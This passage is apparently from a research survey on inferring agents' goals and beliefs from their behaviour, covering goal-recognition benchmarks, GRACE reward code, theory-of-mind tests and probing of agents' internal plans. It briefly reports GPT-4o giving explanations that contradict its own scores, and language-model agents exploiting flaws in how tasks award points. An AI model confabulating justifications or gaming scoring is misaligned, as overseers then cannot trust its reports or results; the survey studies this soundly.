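Gusmão and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o's flat accuracy that it relied on its prior knowledge and failed to use the additional actions. That seems too strong, because its lists of goals also shrank, from 4.1 to 1.8. If it had dropped goals at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 19 per cent. It stayed at about 45 per cent, so GPT-4o must have been more likely to drop wrong goals than right ones. The conclusion fits Dock-Worker Robots better, where GPT-4o's precision when given the whole plan was 13 per cent, about the same as picking one of the seven or so candidates at random.

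In Campus, GPT-4o was 100 per cent accurate however few of the actions it was given. Gusmão and colleagues suggest that its general knowledge was enough for such a simple domain. But with 10 per cent of the actions, it listed an average of 1.9 of the two candidates, and its precision was 53 per cent, little better than chance. Its precision rose to 97 per cent when it was given all the actions, so here it did use them.

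Qwen's results are weak evidence about its ability to infer goals, because it often returned an empty or unusable answer. In Driverlog, its accuracy was 81 per cent when given 70 per cent of the actions and zero when given all of them.

More than half of the problems come from Blocks World, so the overall averages mostly reflect that domain. Gusmão and colleagues ran each model only once on each problem and reported no error bars. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-OSS is too large for this to matter much, but some of the smaller differences may be noise. All four domains kept their usual names, so the models may have benefited from seeing them in training.

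### Explanations written after the answer

Gusmão and colleagues deliberately prompted the models to give the scores before the explanation, so that they would have to commit to an answer before justifying it. Because a language model writes its answer in order, the explanation couldn't have influenced the scores.

The order probably didn't constrain every model equally. GPT-OSS averaged between about 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The required answer was the same length for all three, so GPT-OSS presumably did most of its reasoning before it began the answer. This may explain how GPT-OSS, a small model, beat GPT-5.4. Gusmão and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether asking for the reasoning first would help the other models.

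They also read the explanations, mainly those for Blocks World, and found that these often contradicted the scores. They call this confabulation, a plausible justification that doesn't match the facts or the model's own answer. After seeing the agent put down block D, GPT-4o wrote that no candidate goal explicitly mentioned D's position, although several did. It then gave every candidate the same score, which counted as a correct answer because the true goal was among them.

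In another problem, GPT-4o wrote that the agent had stacked A on W. It then gave the maximum score to a goal that required O on W and M on O, even though the agent had not touched O or M. Someone who trusted the explanation would have misunderstood both the agent and the model.

The models were often overconfident when they saw few actions. In one case, GPT-4o saw only that the agent had picked up O, but it chose a single goal even though several others fit just as well. The choice happened to be right, but the evidence didn't justify it.

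Gusmão and colleagues report that all the models also had a position bias. They gave less weight to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first one. The paper doesn't quantify this effect. One could measure it by giving a model the same problem several times, with the candidate goals in a different order each time.

Some failures occurred because the prompt did not mention that actions might be missing. In one problem, the listed actions were taking A off C, picking up P and stacking P on A. This sequence is impossible because the hand would still be holding A when it picked up P. GPT-5.4 identified the inconsistency but still correctly chose the only candidate with P on A. In another problem with a similar gap, GPT-OSS concluded that nothing could be inferred and gave all 21 candidates equal scores. Qwen once replied only that the actions were impossible.

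GPT-5.4 made a different mistake in the problem with the two towers. It identified the tower of three as complete, but chose the tower of four on the grounds that the agent might still be building. That was possible, but an agent whose goal was the tower of four would have had no reason to put U on T. It would now need ten more actions to take the tower apart and build the right one, for a total of 14, when six would have been enough from the start. Under inverse planning, those wasted actions would have been strong evidence against the taller tower.

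### When nobody supplies the list

A list of candidates makes inference much easier, as it did in the rock, paper, scissors tests. Without one, the possibilities grow quickly. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), where the goal is to spell an English word by stacking lettered blocks, just 9 to 11 blocks allow between 150 and 800 words. The paper proposes that people use the agent's progress to think of possible goals, then check them with Bayesian inference. An observer who sees an agent stack N on G might think of "song" without considering the hundreds of words that don't contain "ng".

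A language model could be well suited to suggesting an agent's goal, because its training text describes many possible goals. But its suggestions still need to be checked against the agent's behaviour. Otherwise the model may name the goal that sounds most natural, which in CoinRun would be getting the coin.

Writing a suggestion as a program can make it easier to check. In *RevengeBench* (2026), twelve language models try to rebuild a hidden game-playing policy as code after watching it play and testing it against opponents they write themselves. Such a program can reproduce what an agent does without containing anything about its goal. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead uses language models to write reward functions.

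### Reward functions as code

GRACE starts with one set of trajectories from an expert, which can be a program or a person, and another that usually comes from an agent acting at random. A language model writes a set of short Python programs based on some of the expert's trajectories. Each program takes a state and returns a number, which should be high for the expert's states and low for the rest. The language model can also identify the expert's states that complete the task, so that the expert's other states count as negative examples.

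An evolutionary search then improves these programs. It measures the fitness f of each reward function r:

f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over other states

D(s) = exp(r(s)) ÷ (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s))

π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action, and D can be read as an estimate of how likely it is that the state came from the expert. Suppose π(a | s) is 0.5. An expert state with a reward of 2 has a D of about 0.94 and adds −0.07 to the first average's total, while one with a reward of −2 has a D of about 0.21 and adds −1.55. The best possible fitness is zero, so programs that give expert states low rewards do badly.

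The search favours programs with high fitness and sends them back to the language model, along with states they scored badly and the rewards they gave those states. The language model rewrites the code to fix the mistakes. The search keeps the best of the old and new programs and repeats the process.

Finally, Sapora and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a new agent on the best reward function. This agent may find ways to earn a high reward without behaving like the expert, so its trajectories can be negative examples for another round of the search. They did this ten times for each MuJoCo task, but found it unnecessary for BabyAI and the Android tasks.

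### How well the rewards worked

MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which agents learn to move simple bodies, such as a one-legged hopper. The table shows the average return of agents trained on the task's true reward, on GRACE's rewards, and with GAIL and AIRL, two established methods that use neural networks to learn from an expert. GAIL and AIRL each had 200 expert trajectories.

| Task | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL | AIRL |
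|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

Agents trained with GRACE's rewards achieved between 77 and 98 per cent of the return that agents achieved with the true reward. Each result is an average over five training runs, and the Walker results varied so much between runs that the differences there mean little. GRACE did worse than the neural networks on Humanoid, the most complex body. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language models had trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe Humanoid's state. Each task took about 2,000 calls to a language model, so the method involved much more than reading a trajectory once.

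BabyAI is a set of grid worlds with tasks such as going to a red ball or opening two doors. GRACE learned from eight expert trajectories per task and GAIL from 2,000, all produced by a program that solves the levels optimally. In 16 of 20 tasks, agents trained on GRACE's rewards succeeded at least as often as agents trained on the true reward. When a single reward function had to cover many tasks, the success rate was 92 per cent with GRACE, 95 per cent with the true reward and 31 per cent with GAIL.

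Three of the 20 tasks were new, so the language model couldn't have seen them in training. In one, which involved opening the door that matched a key, GRACE's agents succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. Both groups succeeded 9 per cent of the time on the second task and 0 per cent on the third, so these two were too hard for the agents to show much about GRACE's rewards.

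In AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, the experts were people using a clock app. GRACE had 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and eight each of starting and pausing a stopwatch. Sapora and colleagues report the results only as training curves, averaged over the three tasks. The timer reward is easy to follow. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for entering correct digits, and 100 for the right time.

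However, the program gets the right time from the user's written instruction. The BabyAI code that Sapora and colleagues show also gets the target, such as "the red ball", from the instruction. In these cases GRACE had to work out what counts as carrying out an instruction, but not what the instruction was.

### What a successful reward says about the expert

A reward function that trains good agents must favour behaviour that the task's true reward also favours, at least in that environment. It need not match what the original agent was pursuing, because many reward functions have the same best policy. In a BabyAI task that involves opening a door in a given location, agents trained on the reward GRACE recovered succeeded every time, while agents trained on the true reward succeeded 39 per cent of the time. The true reward comes only on success, while GRACE's rewards can also give credit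 for progress, which makes learning easier. Success in training therefore reflects how easy the reward is to learn from, as well as how accurately it describes the task.

Sapora and colleagues sometimes made this change on purpose. If agents got stuck, the researchers told the language model to rewrite the reward so that it rose steadily along the expert's trajectories. Potential-based shaping can do this without changing the best policy, but GRACE does not require the new code to use it.

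The published reward for Hopper adds and subtracts points according to the size of numbered features that tended to differ between the expert's states and the others, with no explicit reference to hopping or moving forward. In the standard version of Hopper, feature 5 is forward speed, so the points for a positive value there probably capture part of the task. The other terms seem to describe statistical patterns in the expert's states more than a goal.

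Some of the comments in the code are also wrong. They describe a bonus for negative values of features 0 and 1, but the code subtracts points for both negative and positive values, so the reward is highest when both features are zero. This resembles the confabulation in the goal-recognition study, except that anyone can run the code and see what it does.

Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE can also infer the wrong goal from an expert's behavior. In the task with two doors, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent had to open them. In a task about sorting two balls into different rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping the balls anywhere. An agent acting at random seldom opens the doors in the wrong order or picks up and drops the balls, so it provides few examples that would expose these mistakes. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a suitable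 negative example fixes such errors, but someone has to know which example to add, or a newly trained agent has to produce it by chance.

Comparing returns would not reveal whether the expert had learned the wrong goal. Suppose GRACE were given the CoinRun agent's training runs and produced a reward for reaching the coin. New agents trained on that reward would do very well on those levels, even though the original agent was only moving to the right. A better test would put the original agent and the new ones in levels with the coin somewhere else, and check whether they went to the same place.

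### Agents that err or want the wrong thing

The agents in Gusmão and colleagues' study were planners, which pursued a goal from the list by taking actions that led to it. A trained agent may take pointless actions or never reach its goal. Landmarks can still be useful in some of these cases, since pointless actions don't remove any landmark that the agent has already passed. But a stray action can be a landmark for another goal. If the agent in the tower problem had also picked up R by mistake and put it back, the score for the tower of four would have risen from 0.5 to 0.67.

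Researchers have tests with agents that err in known ways. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses one that Shah and colleagues developed in 2019, with short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident agents in a grid world. An inferred reward scores well if planning to maximize it earns most of the available true reward. The paper compares methods that learn to infer rewards from data, but researchers could use the same test on language models.

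In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), networks trained specifically to recognise goals identified the motivations of language-model agents 98 to 100 per cent of the time. The experiment used over 1.5 million behavioural sequences from 36 predefined profiles, so the networks had advantages that a language model with one trajectory and no list of possible profiles would lack.

Unintended goals are harder to test, because experimenters often don't know exactly what goal an agent has learned. The closest published test with a trained agent appears to be an early one by Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in or near the upper right corner. Agents trained this way tend to learn to go to the corner. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo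 samples of the mouse's runs and a description of the maze, and asked how the training might fail to produce the right goal in other mazes.

In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4 Turbo pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. This was correct for those runs and more useful than a confident guess. But it doesn't identify the goal the mouse had learned, which couldn't be determined from the runs. The question also prompted the model to look for this kind of problem, and the model might have found it from just a description of where the cheese appeared.

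After GPT-4 Turbo suggested moving the cheese around, the researchers recorded the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places and asked the model to choose the better run from each of 1,800 pairs. It preferred the second run in 56 per cent of pairs and the first in 43 per cent, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. A reward learned from these preferences improved the mouse's later performance with seven of the ten reported sizes of training region and matched the original reward with the other three. This is evidence that the model could recognise better behaviour when given the intended goal, but not that it could infer the mouse's own goal.

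Language-model agents pose a similar problem when they exploit a flaw in how a task awards points. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model asked to detect this from 40 trajectories was right only 36.4 per cent of the time, less often than a coin toss would be.

A trained agent's goal may not be something one could pick from a list. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black diamond, in mazes. Most agents were trained in two stages, with a different object to find in each. The researchers then put two objects in a maze, often ones the agent had never seen, and recorded which it reached first.

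The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chose between two objects by the softmax rule, with these scores in place of action values. When they fitted the scores to some pairs of objects, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, so an agent trained to find a red cross would tend to prefer other crosses to other red objects.

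Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features the second stage never rewarded. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. A language model that read only an agent's runs from the second stage could correctly name the object the agent was looking for but have no basis for predicting which of two new objects the agent would choose.

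## Inferring what an agent believes

An agent walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, finds the Japanese one closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. It probably wanted Japanese food and wrongly expected the restaurant to be open, but someone who looked only at where it ate would conclude that it likes Chinese food best. To work out what happened, an observer has to track what the agent could see at each step and infer its desires and beliefs together, because neither explains the route alone.

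Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. A classic test, the Sally-Anne test, checks whether an observer can recognise that someone has a false belief. Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone moves it while she is gone. An observer who expects Sally to look in the new place has failed to separate what Sally knows from what the observer knows. The same mistake is easy to make when reading an agent's trajectory, because it often records the whole state, including parts the agent couldn't see.

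### What a closed door changes

The restaurants come from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025). The agent starts in a room where it can see only the Chinese restaurant. In the second room, it can also see the Mexican restaurant and can stop to eat Chinese food. In the third, it can eat Mexican food and finds out whether the Japanese restaurant, further on, is open.

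Gelpí and colleagues wrote a program that infers the agent's tastes by exact calculation. It assumes that the agent believes each restaurant has a 95 per cent chance of being open until it can see whether it is, takes the shortest path to its favourite, and moves at random 1 per cent of the time. The table applies these assumptions, with some rounding, to the two most informative moves. The Chinese and Mexican restaurants are open and the Japanese one is closed.

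| Agent's ranking | Walks on past Chinese | Turns back on seeing Japanese closed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Chinese, Mexican | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Japanese, Mexican, Chinese | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chinese first (two rankings) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 each |
| Mexican first (two rankings) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 each |

The 0.94 is 0.95 × 0.99, because an agent with the first ranking might settle for Chinese food in case the Japanese restaurant is closed. If the six rankings start out equally likely, the first now has a probability of about 95%.

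Suppose instead that the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent made the same moves. An agent that liked Japanese food best would have no reason to turn back, so the first product falls to about 0.01 and all six rankings are about equally likely again.

The same thing happens if the restaurant was closed but the observer forgets that the agent couldn't see this from the second room. If an agent with the first ranking had known about the closure, it would have stopped for Chinese food, so walking on has a probability of only 0.01. The observer learns nothing about the agent's tastes, even though it saw every move.

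This calculation assumes that the agent's initial belief is known. A reader who must also infer that belief has to consider pairs of desires and beliefs, as with the tea and coffee behind the two doors. If the agent may believe that each of three restaurants is open or closed, it has eight possible beliefs, which combine with six possible rankings to give 48 pairs.

### A network trained to read other agents

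In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to make this kind of inference by predicting what agents would do in small mazes. One part of ToMnet reads an agent's past runs and condenses them into a few numbers that describe its character. A second part does the same for the current run, to describe the agent's state of mind. A third combines both with the current state of the maze and predicts the agent's next action, which object it will pick up, and where it will spend its time. The researchers did not specify what the numbers should stand for. ToMnet learned to produce numbers that helped it predict many different agents, including ones it had never seen.

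Some of the observed agents acted at random, some followed a planning algorithm, and three kinds had learned by reinforcement learning. Of these three, the blind agents sensed only their own last action and reward. The other two kinds saw a five-by-five window of squares, but only one of them had memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and then predicted the behaviour of another 120. It inferred each agent's kind from its past behaviour. It also separated the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by following the wall on its left and one that followed the wall on its right.

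For the false-belief test, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents with memory that had to reach a star before collecting their favourite object. When an agent reached the star, the objects had a 10 per cent chance of swapping places. They staged runs in which the agent saw its favourite object, walked away from it to the star, and might then have to turn back. If the object was within two squares of the agent when it moved, the agent became much less likely to turn back. If the object was further away, the agent did not see the swap and behaved as before.

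Although ToMnet saw the whole maze, including every swap, it predicted both patterns. It slightly overestimated how much distant swaps affected the agent, as if the edge of the agent's vision were blurred. The researchers were most surprised that the results were much the same when ToMnet's training had included no swaps. They took this as a sign that ToMnet had implicitly learned that agents act on their own picture of the world.

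A simpler explanation is that ToMnet learned that distant changes rarely affect an agent's next move, which is true of these agents and can be learned without any notion of belief. This is a harder way to explain a further experiment, in which the agents had different fields of view. ToMnet inferred from past behaviour roughly how far each agent could see, and adjusted its predictions to match. But it might still have learned only the distance beyond which changes rarely affect each agent's next move.

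ToMnet's predictions about behaviour didn't show what an agent believed, so Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports. ToMnet learned that agents with a narrower view were more likely to report false beliefs. The researchers doubted that this method would scale, because it requires access to the agents' beliefs during training.

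Unlike a general language model reading a prompt, ToMnet was trained on runs by agents much like the ones it later had to predict, in mazes of the same kind, so what it learned fitted those agents. When Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on random agents from an unfamiliar population, its predictions got worse. A language model learns mostly from human writing. It can discuss restaurants or mazes without special training, but nothing has adjusted it to how trained agents behave.

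Training on the right agents doesn't make beliefs easy to recover, though. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to ToMnet with separate outputs for beliefs and desires. Its input was the trajectories of simulated pedestrians walking to 24 places. All the places were open, but each pedestrian might wrongly believe that up to five were closed. The network's predictions of whether a pedestrian believed a place was open were correct 76.1 per cent of the time, whereas always answering "open" would have been correct at least 79 per cent of the time.

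Doering and colleagues prefer F1, a measure that combines the share of false beliefs the network found with how often it was right when it reported one. The network scored 33.3 per cent, compared with zero for always answering "open". But always answering "closed" would score between 20 and 31 per cent if the different patterns of belief were equally common. Removing the belief output changed the accuracy of the network's goal predictions by less than one percentage point.

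The weak result is understandable, because the main evidence of a false belief was that a pedestrian had stopped going somewhere. The network saw about 15 earlier walks per pedestrian, spread over 24 places. If a pedestrian rarely went to the library, an observer won't notice when they start to believe it is closed.

### Dividing the work with Bayes' rule

Gelpí and colleagues call their own method LLM-augmented inverse planning, or LAIP. It has a language model supply the probabilities that the restaurant table took from fixed assumptions:

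1. The language model reads a description of the situation and writes a list of hypotheses about what the agent likes, with a prior probability for each.
2. At each step, the prompt states where the agent is, what it can see from there and where it can go. For each hypothesis separately, the language model considers what such an agent would do and gives a probability for each action.
3. The agent moves, and the program updates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. The results become the priors for the next step.

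In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses. The researchers gave each an initial probability of 5 per cent, then used the closed-restaurant trajectory, followed by the same moves with the Japanese restaurant open. No strict ranking explains the moves well in the second case, so they looked at three looser hypotheses, such as that the agent chose at random or wasn't picky. The table shows how much probability each method gave to the hypotheses that fitted best. ReAct and Reflexion are general methods that have a language model reason or review its own work in a loop.

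| Method | Closed: Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican | Open: three looser hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| LAIP | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Plain prompt | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| Starting probabilities | 5% | 15% |

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o became less confident in the right answer than it was at the start. ReAct and Reflexion became more confident that the agent preferred Chinese food, a mistake that comes from looking only at where it ate. LAIP avoided this mistake but remained far less certain than the exact calculation, which considered only six rankings.

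A second study used ten trajectories and seven language models. The table shows how closely the answers from five of the models correlated with those of the exact program.

| Language model | LAIP | LAIP, language model does the arithmetic | LAIP in a single prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
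| Llama 3-70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

GPT-4o could do the arithmetic itself and could predict what an agent with given preferences would do. With plain prompts, though, it didn't use those predictions to infer an agent's preferences from its moves. It did so only when the procedure required it. GPT-3.5 needed help with both the arithmetic and the inference. These models were far behind the best models of late 2026, which may need less help.

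Inferring the agent's beliefs was easier in the restaurant studies than it looks. The researchers stated in the prompt what the agent could see at every step, so the language model never had to work that out from the trajectory. They also wrote the trajectories themselves, and most of these trajectories fitted a sensible agent with clear preferences.

MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people looking for things in an apartment, is a harder test. LAIP raised GPT-4's accuracy on 300 questions about the person's goal from 34.0 to 67.5 per cent, compared with 74.0 per cent for people. Most of the gain came from cases where the person's belief changed during the search, in which accuracy rose from 2.7 to 80.4 per cent. LAIP helped least when the person had a false belief, the kind of case the Sally-Anne test was designed to examine. Accuracy on those questions rose only from 42.7 to 46.6 per cent,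 compared with 76.7 per cent for people and 68.0 per cent for an earlier system that combined inverse planning with a specially trained language model.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) infers goals and beliefs jointly, using a language model's probabilities in place of the agent's policy. *AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of what to infer, by proposing a Bayesian model of the agent and adjusting it as needed.

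### Apples, films and consistency

A language model that interprets the restaurant trajectory correctly may have a general model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, or it may just know a lot about restaurants. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested which was true of GPT-4o in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They looked for a model of other minds that was coherent, applied in different settings, and was consistent between predicting actions from beliefs and desires and inferring beliefs and desires from actions, whether or not it resembled a human one.

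In the first setting, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside but has beliefs about the contents, and he likes at least one of the fruits. A sensible Jason crosses the room only if he thinks the basket has something he likes and the box doesn't. Since this is rare, always answering "box" is right 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a full model of Jason's costs, beliefs and desires than with simpler models that left out some of these, so it passed the test of coherence.

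The second setting replaces fruit with film genres. Jason's counterpart is at a festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and he has beliefs about which one is a romance and which is an action film. The earlier film corresponds to the box and the later one to the basket, so every question about fruit has an equivalent about films. Muchovej and colleagues checked how well GPT-4o's answers in one setting predicted its answers in the other.

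| What GPT-4o had to infer | Correlation between the settings |
|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
| The belief | 0.78 |
| The desire | 0.18 |
| Belief and desire together | 0.39 |

The prompts for the belief questions also stated what the containers really held or what the films really were, which may explain why the correlation for beliefs is high even if beliefs are harder to infer. A model that assumed people believe the truth would answer consistently in both settings while making the Sally-Anne mistake every time. We can't tell from the correlation whether GPT-4o did this.

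The last test compared GPT-4o's predictions with its explanations. If GPT-4o infers from a walk to the basket that Jason likes apples, it should also predict that a Jason who likes apples, with the same beliefs, will walk to the basket. The strict version used Bayes' rule to calculate which explanations GPT-4o's predictions implied, and compared them with the ones it gave. The lenient version only fed each explanation back to GPT-4o and checked whether it predicted the original action. GPT-4o fell short on both versions in both settings.

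Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and explanations are unrelated. Their test doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because they looked for nearly perfect agreement and showed only that it was absent. The drop between settings may also not be a failure, since a reasonable person might mind an 85-minute wait more than a short walk. The method may matter too, because they took GPT-4o's answers from its next-word probabilities, apparently giving it no opportunity to reason in writing first.

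The experiments used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Muchovej and colleagues expected other language models to perform similarly but accepted that future ones might develop a theory of mind. Nobody seems to have published the same tests with newer models, and the closest evidence is mixed. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested models trained to reason before answering, including GPT-5, on Sally-Anne stories and on new versions of puzzles that GPT-3 had got wrong. These models coped better with changes in wording. De Haan and colleagues think the models find the right answer more reliably rather than reason about minds in a new way. By contrast, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't consistently beat other models on theory-of-mind tasks, and that very long reasoning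 tends to accompany failure.

Neither study settles whether a model's predictions and explanations agree, because coping with a reworded story is a different ability. Sally-Anne stories also usually include the fact that Sally has left the room, but a trajectory contains only positions and actions, so the reader has to work out what the agent could see.

### Looking for the belief inside the network

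When experimenters choose an agent's beliefs themselves, they can check an attribution against the script or the simulator's settings. With a trained network, they first have to decide what would count as a belief. A reasonable standard is an internal state that depends on what the agent has observed, can be wrong, and influences what the agent does. The memoryless agents in the ToMnet experiments could not have such a state about an object that had gone out of view. An observer might still say that one of them went back for an object it remembered, when it was only following a wall.

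*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) shows how to check a similar claim, that an agent plans ahead. The agent learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works.

Bush and colleagues began with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's activity. For each square, one set of probes predicted whether the agent would later step there, and from which direction. Another set predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. These probes did much better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed a good deal about the agent's future moves.

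The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths changed when the first path wouldn't work, and the predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving. These results suggested that the agent was forming and revising plans, but the paths might still have had no effect on its actions.

The researchers therefore edited these representations in levels they designed with a short route and a long one. They changed the network's activity so that it represented the agent as starting along the long route and not using the short one. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited. Random edits of a similar size did so in about 28 to 34 per cent. Edits to a box's route worked in 56 to 81 per cent of levels, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for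 random edits.

The Sokoban result concerns a plan rather than a belief, and the agent can't be mistaken about where the boxes are because it sees the whole board. But the same procedure could test for a false belief in one of ToMnet's agents. If the agent holds a false belief after a swap it couldn't see, a probe should find the object's old location in its memory, and changing that record should send the agent somewhere else. The belief reports in the ToMnet study don't meet this standard because, as Rabinowitz and colleagues note, they were only a readout from the agent's memory and had no influence on its actions.

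The editing step matters because, as Dai and colleagues found with hidden Markov models, a network can contain information that it doesn't use. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small language model from OpenAI, as it moved through a maze with a key and a locked door. Before the model had done any reasoning, probes detected with 100 per cent accuracy whether it had the key, even in states that the probes hadn't trained on. Yet the researchers' edits to its internal activity during reasoning gave only limited control over its moves.

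In three examples, the model walked into a wall while correctly reporting that the way was blocked. An observer who assumed the model was acting sensibly would infer that it believed the way was clear. Three chosen examples can't show how common this is, and the model gave its reports in answer to separate questions, not as part of choosing a move. Okcu and colleagues also used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the model's goals from its actions, and found that its moves often conflicted with its apparent beliefs and goals. But when the model reasoned before moving, their estimate predicted only 45.2 per cent of its moves in new states, with four moves to choose from. Some of the conflict may therefore come from errors in the estimated goals.

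None of these studies compared a language model's interpretation of an agent's behaviour with evidence from inside the agent. Okcu and colleagues come closest, but they interpreted the behaviour with a statistical method instead of a language model. Researchers could test this directly by giving a language model the trajectories of agents that had missed a swap, asking where each agent thought the object was, and checking the answers against probes that had passed an editing test. They would need to include agents that return to the old location out of habit, because otherwise a language model could get a perfect score by always answering "where it was before".

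## Reading the trajectory or recalling the task

A language model can answer many questions about an agent without using the agent's history. It can use knowledge of the task to predict what a good agent would do, and give that same answer for every agent. Many of the agents in published tests are planners or well-trained networks, so this shortcut could account for a good share of the correct answers.

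### A predictor that ignores the history

In an invented example, a robot has to cross a building with 20 junctions. At each junction a sign points left or right, and following the sign is always the quickest way out. Four junctions have red floors, and the sign points right at two of them.

A careful robot follows the sign 95 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes at random. A red-floor robot always turns left on red floors and follows the sign everywhere else. A contrary robot always does the opposite of the sign. One predictor, the expert, knows that the signs are right and always predicts that the robot will follow them. A second predictor, the reader, has learned each robot's habits from its earlier runs.

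| Robot | Expert's accuracy | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 95% |
| Red-floor | 90% | 100% |
| Contrary | 0% | 100% |

Testing on the careful robot can't distinguish the two predictors, because nothing in its history would help anyone foresee a random mistake. The expert scores 90 per cent on the red-floor robot overall, but only 50 per cent on the red floors, no better than a coin toss. A test that used mostly careful robots and reported one overall average would make the expert look excellent at predicting what robots do.

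Lu and colleagues' prompts encouraged the expert's approach by describing the agent as "optimally trained". The journal version of the study concludes that the models' beliefs about the best behaviour limited them.

### How rational models expect others to be

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly language models expect people to make sensible decisions. It used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The study treats picking the gamble with the higher expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability, as the rational choice. The language models reasoned step by step and predicted what a person would choose.

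| Source of the choices | Correlation with the rational rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama3-70b | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

All five models predicted that people would follow the rule more closely than they do. Reasoning made this worse. When GPT-4-Turbo answered without reasoning, its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the rule and 0.60 with people's choices, the latter almost as high as with reasoning.

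When a prompt asked GPT-4o to predict how monkeys would choose, the model relaxed its assumption of rationality and gave less rational answers, which happened to be closer to what people do. A prompt that calls an agent "optimally trained" probably has the opposite effect.

Liu and colleagues didn't show the models any individual's earlier choices, so their results describe the initial assumptions of these models, all from 2024, and don't show how much a trajectory would change them. The study also found that people make the same assumption about each other. When GPT-4o inferred someone's preferences from their choices, its inferences correlated with human inferences at 0.97. A human reviewer may therefore find a model's account of an agent convincing because the reviewer shares the model's mistaken assumption.

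### Failures with the task disguised

One way to look for recall is to hide which task the agent was doing. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tried this with explanations of agents' failures in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, a workshop paper from August 2026. They trained agents by reinforcement learning and collected 47 failures in Frozen Lake and 44 in Lunar Lander. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and sometimes slips sideways. In Lunar Lander, it has to land a spacecraft gently between two markers.

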